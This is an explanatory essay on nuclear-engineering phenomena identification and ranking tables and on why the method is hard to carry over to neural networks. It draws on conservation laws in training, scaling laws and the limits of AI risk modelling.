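# Why phenomena ranking methods built for reactors are hard to apply to neural networks

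## What a phenomena identification and ranking table is

A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) lists the physical processes that could change the outcome of an accident. Each process gets two scores, one for how much it matters to the outcome and one for how well it is understood. A panel of experts draws up the list, gives the scores (normally high, medium or low) and writes down its reasons. Nuclear engineers in the United States developed the method in the late 1980s. Regulators and laboratories still use it to decide which experiments to fund and which parts of a computer model to improve first.

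Trained neural networks, the software behind current AI systems, seem to pose a similar planning problem. They can do far more things that might affect safety than researchers have time to study, so someone has to choose which to study. Nobody appears to have published a PIRT of a leading AI model, so most of the evidence on whether the method would work for them comes from related ways of ranking risks. The method also depends on features of reactors that its users rarely need to mention. These features are easiest to see in the problem its inventors were trying to solve.

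### Origin in a rule about emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fission products are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must return water to the fuel before the metal tubes around it, called cladding, overheat. Engineers cannot stage this kind of loss-of-coolant accident in a working power plant, so they simulate it with a large computer program, called a code.

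From January 1974, US regulations prescribed how to do the calculation. Many of the prescribed assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. For instance, analysts had to assume 1.2 times the decay heat given in the professional standard of the day. The calculated cladding temperature had to stay below 2200°F (about 1200°C), and oxidation could not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) cites an early attempt to measure the pessimism. When analysts removed five of the assumptions one after another, the peak temperature in the later part of the accident, when water refills the core, fell by about 700°F.

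The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the rule in September 1988. In its Federal Register notice (1988), the agency conceded that the old methods, though conservative, did not accurately calculate what would happen in a plant. They could lead to worse cooling-system designs and operating procedures, and they restricted some reactors unnecessarily. Plant owners could keep using the old method. They could also now use a "best-estimate" (realistic) calculation, provided they quantified its uncertainty and included that uncertainty when they compared the result with the limits, which did not change.

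The PIRT comes from that proviso. A realistic calculation covers dozens of interacting processes, and analysts now had to state how wrong the code might be about them. The NRC and its contractors developed a procedure for this, the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty method (CSAU). In its fourteen steps, analysts specify the accident and the plant, identify and rank the processes (step 3, the PIRT), check the code against experiments on those processes, and combine the remaining errors into one statement of the result's uncertainty. Boyack and colleagues gave an economic reason for the ranking. Quantifying the uncertainty of every process would cost too much, and it would be wasteful because the processes do not influence the plant equally.

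Their worked example was a large pipe break in a Westinghouse four-loop reactor. The experts ranked six items highest, among them the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and the tendency of emergency water to bypass the core. For the phase when coolant is rushing out, the team varied seven parameters linked to the top items. It fitted simple formulas to 184 temperatures calculated with the code and sampled the formulas 50,000 times. In 95% of the samples, the peak temperature was at or below 1447°F. Allowances for five effects that the code or the plant model left out or got wrong raised the final figure to 1572°F, more than 600°F under the limit.

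Step 4 of CSAU requires a "frozen" version of the code, so that nobody can change the program after the evaluation and leave its conclusions unsupported. The NRC rule requires an owner to report, within thirty days, errors or changes in the calculation that move the peak temperature by more than 50°F. The NRC adds up the absolute sizes of the shifts, so two large errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

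The NRC did not require owners to use CSAU, and some outside reviewers doubted that the agency could demonstrate it in full. *The role of the PIRT process* (Wilson and Boyack, 1998) describes how engineers nevertheless applied the ranking step outside CSAU, using it more generally to identify the phenomena a safety code has to represent and rank them by importance.

### The procedure

By 2007 the NRC had a standard nine-step version of the process; other accounts divide the same work into fifteen steps. A good example is the NRC's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, a set of exercises on a planned helium-cooled reactor with a graphite core. An eleven-member panel from national laboratories and universities produced the volume on accidents and heat flow.

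A panel begins by agreeing on the issue and the table's purpose. Here the issue was how much each phenomenon matters for predicting the course of an accident, and how well existing data and analysis can characterise it. The purpose was to identify the research and computer tools the NRC would need to review a licence application it expected.

Next the panel defines the scenario, which means the system, the starting event and the conditions. The gas-cooled reactor panel chose six kinds of accident, such as a loss of the forced helium flow with the system still under pressure, and the same loss after the helium has leaked out. It added normal operation because the plant's prior state affects how an accident unfolds. Analysts often divide a scenario into time phases, chosen so that the main processes do not change much within each one.

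The panel next settles on a figure of merit, the measurable outcome against which it will judge importance. The NRC panel used figures of merit at several levels. The highest was the radiation dose at the site boundary, followed by the dose to workers, the fraction of fuel that fails, and more local quantities such as the fraction of fuel that stays above a critical temperature for too long. The lower levels are useful because an expert can often connect a particular flow of helium to a fuel temperature without tracing its effects all the way to a radiation dose. A figure of merit need not involve radiation. *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise* (Olivier and Nowlen, 2008) describes a panel of seven fire scientists who considered fires at nuclear plants. For a fire in the main control room, their figure of merit was the time until the operators have to abandon the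 room.

Analysts then divide the plant into components (core, vessel, pumps and so on) and combine these with the time phases into a grid. The panel goes through the grid and, drawing on earlier experience, lists whatever could plausibly happen in each cell. The gas-cooled reactor panel, for example, had the operating history of Fort St. Vrain in Colorado and of two German reactors, the AVR and the THTR-300, as well as the NRC's review of an earlier design. It also counted factors and characteristics as phenomena, so its list includes properties of graphite as well as processes such as the mixing of gas.

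Panelists then score each phenomenon for importance and knowledge level. Importance is high if the phenomenon has a "controlling influence" on the figure of merit, medium if its influence is moderate and low if it is small. The NRC defined a high knowledge level as roughly 70 to 100% of complete knowledge and understanding, medium as 30 to 70% and low as less than 30%. Nobody can really measure what fraction of complete knowledge a field has, so it seems best to treat these percentages as a way to get panelists to use "high", "medium" and "low" in roughly the same sense.

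The knowledge score was introduced after the importance score. In CSAU, the table ranked only importance, and analysts dealt with gaps in knowledge in later steps, when they compared the code with experiments. *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* (2014), a Japanese paper, still treats knowledge ranking as an extra step outside the typical procedure. The fire panel gave two knowledge scores, one for the state of knowledge and one for how well existing modelling tools could predict the phenomenon.

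Every score has a written rationale beside it, so a later reader can see why a phenomenon received that score and reopen the question if the reason no longer holds. In the gas-cooled reactor exercise, the panelists generally filled in their own tables before the discussion, and some changed their scores afterwards. The combined table gives the average score, with an asterisk where the vote was close and room for a minority view, since panelists sometimes disagree widely.

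How a finished table is used depends on who commissioned it. The NRC planned to use this one to set research priorities, decide which analytical tools to develop, specify test data, and prepare to review the vendors' safety cases. A table can also influence regulation fairly directly. According to the NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*, an exercise on chromium-coated fuel cladding was instrumental in the agency's interim guidance to its staff on that material.

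### Four rows from a real table

These rows come from the gas-cooled reactor panel's table for normal operation, at 20 to 100% of full power. The reasons are condensed.

| Phenomenon | Importance | Reasons | Knowledge | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core coolant bypass flow (helium that does not directly cool the fuel) | High | Determines how much cooling the fuel gets, and so its temperature and failure rate; varies as the gaps between graphite blocks shift | Low (close vote) | Instruments are impractical in one of the two core designs; poor ability to model the flow; a dissenting entry reads "knowledge adequate" |
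| Viscosity and friction of the coolant | High | Determines core temperatures | High | Helium's properties are familiar, and standard friction formulas exist for cores of stacked blocks; formulas for cores of loose pebbles show a wide spread |
| Flow distribution in the outlet plenum (the space where hot helium leaves the core) | High | Hot spots and steep temperature gradients can damage structures and equipment downstream; the problem led to failures at the THTR | Low (close vote) | Very complex turbulent mixing of jets over a large range of temperatures |
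| Effective thermal conductivity of the core | Low | At full flow the moving helium carries most of the heat | Medium | The panel refers to its entry for loss of forced circulation |

A PIRT score applies to a phenomenon only in a particular scenario, so the last row would be misleading outside its own. Conduction through the core hardly matters while helium is flowing. After the helium has leaked away, conduction is the dominant way for heat to get from the fuel to the reactor vessel, and the fuel reaches its peak temperature about two days into the accident. Bypass flow, by contrast, is of high importance in normal operation, but the NRC panel called it insignificant once the system has lost its pressure.

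The panel also had trouble because the reactor's designers had not yet chosen between stacked hexagonal blocks of fuel and a bed of loose pebbles, and many scores depended on the choice. For the formulas that describe heat transfer to the helium, the panel gave separate scores, rating knowledge high for the block design and medium for the pebbles. An unsettled design is therefore awkward for a PIRT even in nuclear engineering. It helped that there were only two main candidates, and that both were based on earlier reactors with years of operating records.

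### Why high importance with low knowledge goes to the top

The panel's summary lists the phenomena of high importance with medium or low knowledge, which the NRC considered the most significant results. The list includes bypass flow and outlet plenum flow. It leaves out the viscosity of helium, which matters just as much to the temperature of the fuel but is already well known.

The logic is that of ordinary error propagation. Suppose the figure of merit F depends on several quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, each with its own independent and fairly small uncertainty σ₁, σ₂. Then the uncertainty in F is approximately

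σ_F² ≈ (∂F/∂x₁)² σ₁² + (∂F/∂x₂)² σ₂² + …

The derivative measures how strongly F responds to a quantity, which is roughly what an importance score represents. The σ is large where knowledge is poor. A term is large only if neither factor is small, so an important phenomenon with a tiny σ adds very little, as does a poorly understood one that barely affects F.

Suppose, for illustration, that peak fuel temperature rises by 10 degrees for every percentage point of bypass flow, and that engineers know the bypass flow only to within 5 points. That contributes 50 degrees of uncertainty. A second quantity affects the temperature equally per percentage point, but engineers know it to within half a point, so it contributes only 5 degrees. The combined uncertainty is √(50² + 5²), or just over 50 degrees. Eliminating the second uncertainty would still leave 50 degrees, while halving the first would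 leave about 25.

Panels normally assign the letters from an intuitive sense of both factors instead of doing this arithmetic. *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis* (Yurko and Buongiorno, 2011), however, argues for ranking processes from the safety code's point of view. The letters cannot account for a phenomenon that is missing from the list. If x₃ has no row, its term is absent from the sum, and nothing in the table shows that the sum is too small.

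### Ranking by pairs

It is hard for an expert to rank forty phenomena at once. For a 1989 assessment of a reactor code, engineers at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory broke the task into comparisons of two items at a time. They used the analytical hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty had developed for decisions in general. *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (Dimenna and Larson, 1990) explains how this works and introduces the method with the example of choosing a new car.

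The analyst puts the items in a square matrix A and enters, for each pair, how much more important item i is than item j, from 1 for equal to 9 for absolute importance. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. In the car example, price scores 4 against comfort and 3 against dealer service, and comfort scores 2 against service. The weights w come from the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which is the solution of

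A w = λ_max w

with the largest eigenvalue λ_max. Scaled to add up to one, they are 0.63 for price, 0.22 for comfort and 0.15 for service.

These judgements are slightly inconsistent. If price is four times as important as comfort and three times as important as service, then service should be slightly more important than comfort, but the buyer said the opposite. The method can still be used with inconsistent judgements, and it includes an index of how inconsistent they are. If the judgements about n items were perfectly consistent, λ_max would equal n, so the index is (λ_max − n)/(n − 1), which is about 0.05 here. Analysts compare the index with what random entries would produce.

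A reactor analysis has more levels, with time intervals divided into components and components into phenomena. Dimenna and Larson analyzed an accident in which the steam generators lost all their feedwater. Their criterion was whether operators could keep the core under water by injecting coolant at high pressure and letting it out through a relief valve. In the first interval, which lasts under ten minutes, the steam generators boil dry, and the heat produced and stored in the core scores 9. In the second, which lasts several hours, decay heat drops to 7, the formation of steam pockets in the core, cold leg and pressurizer scores 9, and the injected flow scores 7. A single table for the whole accident would have obscured this change in the rankings.

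Dimenna and Larson acknowledged weaknesses in the method. There is no set procedure for building the hierarchy, and the result depends on how the analyst builds it and on the number scale used. "Weak importance" counts as 3 on Saaty's scale, and the calculation treats this as three times the importance, so items of middling importance tend to be outweighed. When Dimenna and Larson tried a scale of 1 to 5 on the car problem, the two lower-ranked cars changed places. They concluded that small differences between final scores should not be given much weight. In their view, the procedure adds information only by making analysts consider interactions they might otherwise neglect. It also leaves a record of each judgement, which is perhaps its main practical advantage over a show of hands.

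Later nuclear engineers built on the idea. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis*, for example, combines pairwise ranking with a formal measure of how much each phenomenon contributes to the uncertainty.

### Choosing research themes

*Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems*, a Japanese paper, moved the method further from its origins. It responded to a concern that researchers choose their own topics, often at universities removed from practical work, and that their research therefore increasingly fails to match industry's needs. The study asked a panel what would most improve one technical field, the detection of cracks in metal components with ultrasound or electrical eddy currents. The panel had more than ten members from industry and more than ten from universities and other research institutions.

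They kept the core of the PIRT. The scenario became a signal travelling from the probe into the metal, off the crack and back. The two figures of merit were how reliably an inspection finds a crack and how accurately it measures the crack's size. The panel listed the factors that could influence either one, derived research themes from them, and ranked the themes by importance and the factors by the state of knowledge. They dropped the division into time phases and components because the object was simple enough without it. They also dropped the pairwise comparison.

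The panel considered only physical events in the metal, leaving out the inspector's skill and the equipment's performance. It also compared its list of factors with one that a European inspection network had drawn up independently. Apart from the factors the panel had deliberately excluded, the two lists mostly matched, which is decent evidence that the panel had not overlooked much. This check was possible because others had already studied the same subject.

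Fuel researchers have used PIRTs in a similar way. In *Assessment of swelling and constituent redistribution in uranium-zirconium fuel*, Williams, Wachs and colleagues (2020) drew up tables for a metal fuel that still lacked predictive models after more than thirty years of study. They wanted to know which changes in the fuel's microstructure to study first, and singled out swelling and the migration of the alloy's ingredients. So a PIRT does not require a finished theory, although these researchers could keep irradiating and cutting open the same material that had been studied thirty years before.

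### What aircraft certification does instead

Aviation is the other industry that people tend to cite as a model for AI safety, but the PIRT is not one of its standard certification methods. Builders of large aircraft start with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what happens if each one fails, and classify the failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. Each class has a permitted probability. A catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a major one no more than about once in a hundred thousand. Engineers also work from the bottom up with failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences.

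Both methods rank failures, whereas a PIRT ranks processes that may occur in a machine that is working properly, such as the flow of helium around the fuel. Aviation assessments also pair severity with a probability that the design has to meet. In a PIRT, the second rating is an estimate of how much the experts still don't know. A hazard assessment therefore leads to design requirements, such as a second hydraulic system, while a PIRT mostly leads to more research.

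### The minimum on neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The input is converted to a list of numbers x. Each layer computes something like f(Wx + b), where W and b hold that layer's weights and f is a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

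The weights start out as random numbers. During training, an algorithm runs the network on existing text, measures how badly it predicted the next token (the loss, L), and nudges each weight w in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Developers repeat this update over an enormous amount of text, then train the network further on sample answers, on human ratings, or on tasks where a computer can check the result. Training produces a particular set of weights, which is called a model version when a company releases it under a name. Any further training changes the weights and makes a different version, even if the product name stays the same.

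A prompt is the text that a model receives. It usually includes instructions from the company that runs the service as well as the user's request. Changing the prompt can greatly change what the model does, even though its weights stay the same. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the program often picks tokens partly at random.

Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic and adjusts the weights, and they choose the training data and the loss, but they do not write the behaviour. If an ordinary program refuses a request, an engineer can search for the line that makes it refuse. In a neural network the refusal comes from billions of multiplications, none of which is individually about refusing, and researchers can so far trace only some of them to something a person would recognise. The gas-cooled reactor panel could look at a drawing of the core, see gaps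 between the graphite blocks and conclude that helium would flow through them. A neural network's weights can all be read too, but nobody can yet predict from reading them what the model will do.

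## What physical law gives the ranking, and what neural networks offer instead

Conservation of mass, momentum and energy limits which processes can belong on a reactor panel's list before any panelist gives an opinion. It also lets the panelists compare very different processes in the same units. Neural networks seem to have no equivalent. This is probably the most natural reason to doubt that a PIRT would work for them, and it has some merit, although the simple version of the argument is wrong.

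### Ranking with an energy balance

Take a reactor that has shut down and lost its coolant, with emergency water now flowing in. The numbers here are invented. The fuel produces 20 MW of decay heat, the injected water carries away 18 MW, and 0.2 MW escapes through the walls. The rest has to go somewhere, so it heats the fuel and the metal around it:

C dT/dt = Q_decay − Q_water − Q_wall = 20 − 18 − 0.2 = 1.8 MW

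T is the temperature and C is the heat needed to raise it by one degree. If C is 100 MJ per degree, the temperature rises by about 65 degrees an hour.

Suppose the panel has underestimated the wall loss by half. Correcting it lowers the heating from 1.8 to 1.6 MW, so the temperature climbs about 11% more slowly. An error of only 10% in the cooling from the injected water is 1.8 MW, enough to double the heating or stop it. The panel therefore ranks wall loss low and injected water high, and an expert who disagreed would have to dispute one of the numbers.

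The equation also limits what can go on the list. A process can change this temperature only by adding heat, removing heat, or altering how much heat the materials store, and the panel can check these possibilities one at a time. If the panel still misses a process, an experiment can reveal the omission. For example, very hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam and gives off heat. If a team had left out this reaction and its instruments showed the materials heating at 2.5 MW instead of 1.8, it would know that an unlisted process was supplying the other 0.7 MW, but not which process. Balances of mass and momentum provide similar checks on water levels and flows.

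Conservation of energy is not enough to calculate the 18 MW. Engineers also need to know how quickly heat passes from the cladding into a churning mixture of steam and water, and they get this from formulas fitted to experiments. The result can be far off even when the calculation conserves energy. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* gives figures for a test at LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho built for deliberate loss-of-coolant accidents. The calculated peak cladding temperature was 1050 K, and the measured peak was 1170 K.

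Physics does not produce one correct list either. The same paper compares several PIRTs for a large pipe break in similar four-loop plants and finds that their lists differ considerably, which it calls a serious issue. The lists differ partly because panels disagree about what counts as a phenomenon. Early panels mostly listed actual processes, such as water flashing into steam, while later ones added conditions such as the initial core power. An international effort to draw up a common list counted 67 phenomena even though it included only actual processes. Conservation fixes the total that the rows must add up to, but panels can still choose how finely to divide it.

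### From the test rig to the plant

Engineers check their codes against experiments in systems much smaller than a power plant, so they need a reason to believe that what matters in the small system also matters in the large one. Dimensionless groups, which are ratios with no units, provide it. Dividing each term of the energy balance by the decay heat gives

1 = 0.90 + 0.01 + 0.09

for the injected water, the walls and the remaining heating. A smaller system with the same three ratios has the same ranking, whatever its power in megawatts.

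The best-known group is the Reynolds number, ρvD/μ, where ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, D the pipe's diameter and μ the viscosity. It indicates whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. Since only the combination matters, an experiment with one fluid can stand in for an experiment with another. The Idaho National Laboratory has a large flow loop filled with light mineral oil, which suits optical measurement. *Verification and Validation Strategy for LWRS Tools* (Stoots, Larson and colleagues, 2012) mentions that engineers used the loop to study flow in the lower plenum of the planned gas-cooled reactor. The NRC's panel had rated the mixing of hot helium there as important and poorly understood.

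Dimensionless groups can also show when a test rig would give the wrong ranking. Suppose a rig has a hundredth of the plant's power and volume but its full height, so that gravity drives the water in the same way. Its cross-section is a hundredth of the plant's, so its circumference and side wall area are a tenth. If each square metre of wall loses as much heat as in the plant, the rig loses 0.02 MW of its 0.2 MW, or 10%, compared with 1% in the plant. An engineer can calculate this before building the rig, and then add insulation or correct for the difference.

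Real rigs involve such compromises. According to Stoots and colleagues, the Semiscale facility in Idaho kept the plant's heights but had an electrically heated core of at most 2 MW. The APEX facility at Oregon State University is a quarter as tall as the plant it imitates, and events in it take half as long. Methods for choosing such scales began to attract serious attention in the 1980s.

### Ranking by calculation

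The quantitative PIRT replaces the panel's letter rankings with the effect of each input on a safety code's output. The energy balance can serve as a simple example of such a code, with the heating rate as its figure of merit. The uncertainties in this table are also invented.

| Input | Value | Uncertainty | Effect on heating | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling by injected water | 18 MW | 10% | 1.8 MW | 95% |
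| Decay heat | 20 MW | 2% | 0.4 MW | 5% |
| Wall loss | 0.2 MW | 50% | 0.1 MW | 0.3% |

Each value in the last column is the square of that effect divided by the sum of the squares. Decay heat is the largest term in the balance, yet it accounts for little of the uncertainty because engineers know it well. The paper on the modified PIRT also treats decay heat as high in importance and low in uncertainty.

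A real code has too many interacting inputs to rank by hand, so analysts run it repeatedly with different inputs and measure how the output responds. Yurko and Buongiorno wanted the ranking to come from the code because the uncertainty has to propagate through the code's equations. What a panel thinks dominates in the plant may not dominate in the calculation. The ranking still omits any process that the programmers left out, as a panel's table would.

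This kind of sensitivity calculation is easier for a neural network than for a reactor. The training algorithm already computes how the loss responds to every weight, and the same technique can compute how the probability of any output responds to any weight or any part of the input. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and every update. They see its complexity as the obstacle to understanding it.

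Someone could already produce a quantitative table that ranks a network's billions of weights in exact numerical order, but it would be useless. A row reading "weight 4,812,077,316" does not describe anything a panel could discuss or design an experiment about, and its score would change with the prompt. A reactor's equations have terms such as wall loss and decay heat, which are at the right level of detail for rows. A neural network's equations describe single weights and the whole output, and researchers have named only some of what lies between those levels.

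### Conserved quantities in training

It would be wrong to say that neural networks have no conservation laws. Mathematicians have proved several. The simplest concerns a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another, with no nonlinear function in between:

f(x) = W₂ W₁ x

The loss L depends on the weights only through the product W = W₂W₁. Let G stand for ∂L/∂W. By the chain rule,

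∂L/∂W₁ = W₂ᵀ G and ∂L/∂W₂ = G W₁ᵀ

Now let the training steps become infinitely small, so that the weights slide continuously downhill. This idealisation is called gradient flow:

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀ G and dW₂/dt = −G W₁ᵀ

The product rule then gives

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = −W₂ᵀ G W₁ᵀ − W₁ Gᵀ W₂

d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = −W₁ Gᵀ W₂ − W₂ᵀ G W₁ᵀ

The right-hand sides are equal, so W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for any two neighbouring layers without a nonlinearity between them. They also proved a weaker version for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In these networks, the sum of each hidden neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant.

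This is a real conservation law, but it is of little use for ranking behaviours. If each matrix is a single number, then f(x) = w₂w₁x and the conserved quantity is w₁² − w₂². The weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function, multiplying the input by 6, but their conserved values are −5 and −35. The weights (0, √5) also have the value −5, but they turn every input into zero.

The law comes from a symmetry: doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. The conserved quantity measures where the weights sit among the settings that give the same output. Emmy Noether found this link between symmetries and conserved quantities in physics, and Simon and colleagues list further examples in the components of modern language models. But while conservation of energy in a reactor constrains the fuel temperature, which the panel cares about, the law in this network constrains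 the balance of weights between two layers, which can vary in infinitely many ways without changing the output.

That can still affect where training ends up. Du and colleagues used the result to explain why the weights in different layers of a trained network tend to have similar overall sizes. Small starting weights are nearly balanced, and gradient flow keeps them that way. This is useful to theorists of training, but a panel that wants to know whether a model will help somebody write malware does not learn much from it.

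Real training also breaks the law, because the steps are not infinitely small. In the two-number example, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. One step of size η changes the constant to

(w₁² − w₂²)(1 − η²g²)

Suppose the weights are (2, 3), the target product is 10, the loss is half the squared error and η is 0.01. Then g is −4, and the step moves the weights to (2.12, 3.08). The product goes from 6 to about 6.53, while the conserved value changes by only 0.16%, from −5 to −4.992, so the law remains a good approximation at this step size. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved under certain assumptions that the error in ordinary stochastic training is bounded by a term proportional to the square of the step size. They also derived conservation laws for the building blocks of transformers, the design behind large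 language models.

Other features of practical training disrupt these conservation laws more. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, so the conserved quantity shrinks at a known rate instead of staying constant. They also tend to train language models with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each derivative. For a two-layer linear network and for an attention layer, they found numerically that no conservation laws remained, except when each matrix was a single number. Even a conservation law that held exactly would provide no new information after release, because the company has stopped training and all the weights are constant anyway.

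Probability is perhaps a better candidate for a budget. The probabilities of all the responses a model might give to a prompt must add up to one, so a panel could in principle compare behaviours by their shares. But a small share does not imply a small effect. Wall loss at 1% of the heat is unimportant because a megawatt through the wall affects the temperature as much as a megawatt into the water, whereas a response that turns up once in a million conversations might do more harm than all the others together. The shares also depend on what people ask, and nobody can list all the possible responses.

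### What scaling laws predict

The most successful regularities in deep learning are scaling laws. Researchers train a series of networks of the same general design, measure the loss on text that the networks have not seen, and find that it falls along a smooth curve as they increase the size of the network, the amount of data or the amount of computing. The curve is close to a power law. Ignoring the minimum below which the loss cannot go, it has the form

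L = a C^(−α)

where C is the computing used for training, and a and α come from fitting the curve to small runs. With an exponent of 0.05, for illustration, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Developers can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model from cheap ones, and they use such curves to decide how to divide their computing between a larger network and more data.

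Nobody can yet derive a scaling law's exponent from the data and the network's design across realistic settings, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. This should not count heavily against scaling laws. Boyle described how gases respond to pressure long before anyone had a theory of molecules, and reactor engineers routinely use fitted formulas for heat transfer.

The more serious limitation is that the curve tracks the average loss over every token in the test text, so a change that affects few tokens barely shows. Suppose one token in a million depends on some dangerous piece of knowledge, and a larger model gives the correct token a probability of 90% where a smaller model gave it 1%. The loss on that token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000045. Even an excellent forecast of the average could therefore give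 no warning that the larger model would have this knowledge.

Two models with the same loss may also behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, infinitely many functions fit any training set but differ elsewhere. Training runs with identical designs can reach qualitatively different solutions. The agenda treats scaling laws and sudden jumps in capability as established observations, but says the field lacks "a concise, predictive theory" connecting them to individual weight updates.

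For a PIRT, scaling laws are a bit like a reliable formula for the reactor's total heat output, and it would be strange to ignore them. But if a panel used the loss as its figure of merit, it would give a low score to almost any rare behaviour, including those whose risks it had met to assess.

### The case for a coming theory

This gap may close as theories improve. Simon and colleagues make the fullest recent case that a predictive theory is on its way. They want this theory, which they call "learning mechanics", to describe the forces that shape training and predict measurable results from first principles, as mechanics does for moving bodies. Some of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, but the predictions that hold for networks of realistic complexity are more relevant here.

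One result concerns the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½sw², where w is the displacement from the minimum and s is the curvature. A training step of size η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If s exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1 and w swings back and forth with growing amplitude. In experiments that used the full training set at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there, and training did not diverge. Theorists have since explained how the swings push the weights toward flatter regions, and their calculations of the weights' path match experiments closely.

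Another result closely resembles scaling up from a test rig to a plant. Ordinarily, the best step size shrinks as developers make the layers wider, so a setting tuned on a small network fails on a large one. The maximal update parameterization adjusts the step size and the starting weights with the width so that the best setting stays nearly the same, and developers can tune a small model and copy the result to a large one. The theory strictly applies only to extremely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. Simon and colleagues compare such results to the Reynolds number, which lets an engineer predict turbulence without calculating how the fluid will move.

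The comparison with reactor scaling is fair, but only the training setting carries over from a small neural network to a large one. When an engineer matches a reactor's dimensionless groups at a different scale, the ranking of the phenomena carries over too. There is no equivalent argument that the same behaviours will matter in small and large models.

Similarity between models is more promising. Simon and colleagues cite image generators of quite different designs that turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, and studies in which the internal patterns of different networks became more alike as the networks grew and improved. If such similarity extended to behaviours that affect safety, a panel could reuse much of its work from one model to the next. The evidence is mixed so far, since the amount of similarity depends heavily on how it is measured, and AISI's remark about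 identical designs reaching different solutions is a reason for doubt.

The paper also answers the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory, arguing that deep learning became successful only recently and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. It concedes that a first-principles account of large language models will be difficult to achieve, but predicts that partial theories will be useful well before one exists. To address behaviour, it divides the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the working parts inside a trained network and remains largely qualitative, is the biology. Psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and is the farthest of these from learning mechanics.

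This last concession matters most for a PIRT, because nearly all the rows a safety panel would want concern psychology. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) described the kind of understanding needed to predict odd behaviour as "currently mostly absent". AISI still describes most explanations of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs as stories told after the fact.

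A PIRT of a training run would be easier to draw up. The figure of merit could be the final loss, or whether the run stays stable, and the rows could include curvature and the noise from training on small batches of data, for which there is some quantitative theory. Developers would probably find such a table useful, but it would rank hazards to the training run rather than those posed by the finished model.

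### The objection about closed lists

Some risk researchers think the attempt to list what can go wrong is a bigger problem than the missing equations. They have made this objection to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), another nuclear industry method that, like PIRT, starts from a list. In a PRA, analysts begin with a disaster such as damage to the core, work back to the combinations of component failures that would cause it, and combine the probabilities. The NRC published the first large PRA in 1975.

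*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a power grid. An assessor can map the generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and calculate how often blackouts will occur. Despite their efforts, interpretability researchers have not been able to break neural networks into components like these. The paper contrasts engineered systems, which follow "immutable physics" and hard-coded rules, with AI systems, whose decision rules are opaque and often change, since further training or a new release can rewrite them. It compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

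*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, states the objection more directly: classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance. General-purpose AI systems have an open-ended range of abilities, so they can fail in new ways that "defy traditional closed-world assumptions". The consequences of a failure also depend on how people behave and where they use the system.

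Jackson and colleagues mention that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms, has many overlapping entries. An engineer who counted the same megawatt twice would notice that the energy balance no longer matched the measurements, but there is no total to check against when someone counts the same AI risk twice under different names. Interactions are a related difficulty. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might affect each other, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified.

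The contrast between neural networks and the unchanging physics of reactors seems overstated. A model version with fixed weights applies the same arithmetic on every run, so its rules are as constant as those governing a reactor. But a panel lacks a way to derive a list of what the model will do from those rules.

Reactor engineers also had no complete list to work from. During the 1970s, test programmes concentrated on the sudden, complete break of a main coolant pipe, which engineers then took to be the worst case. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was of a different kind, and according to Stoots and colleagues, safety research worldwide immediately shifted toward smaller breaks with complications, such as a loss of outside power. Engineers had known all the conservation laws before the accident, but those laws were not enough to identify which accident to worry about.

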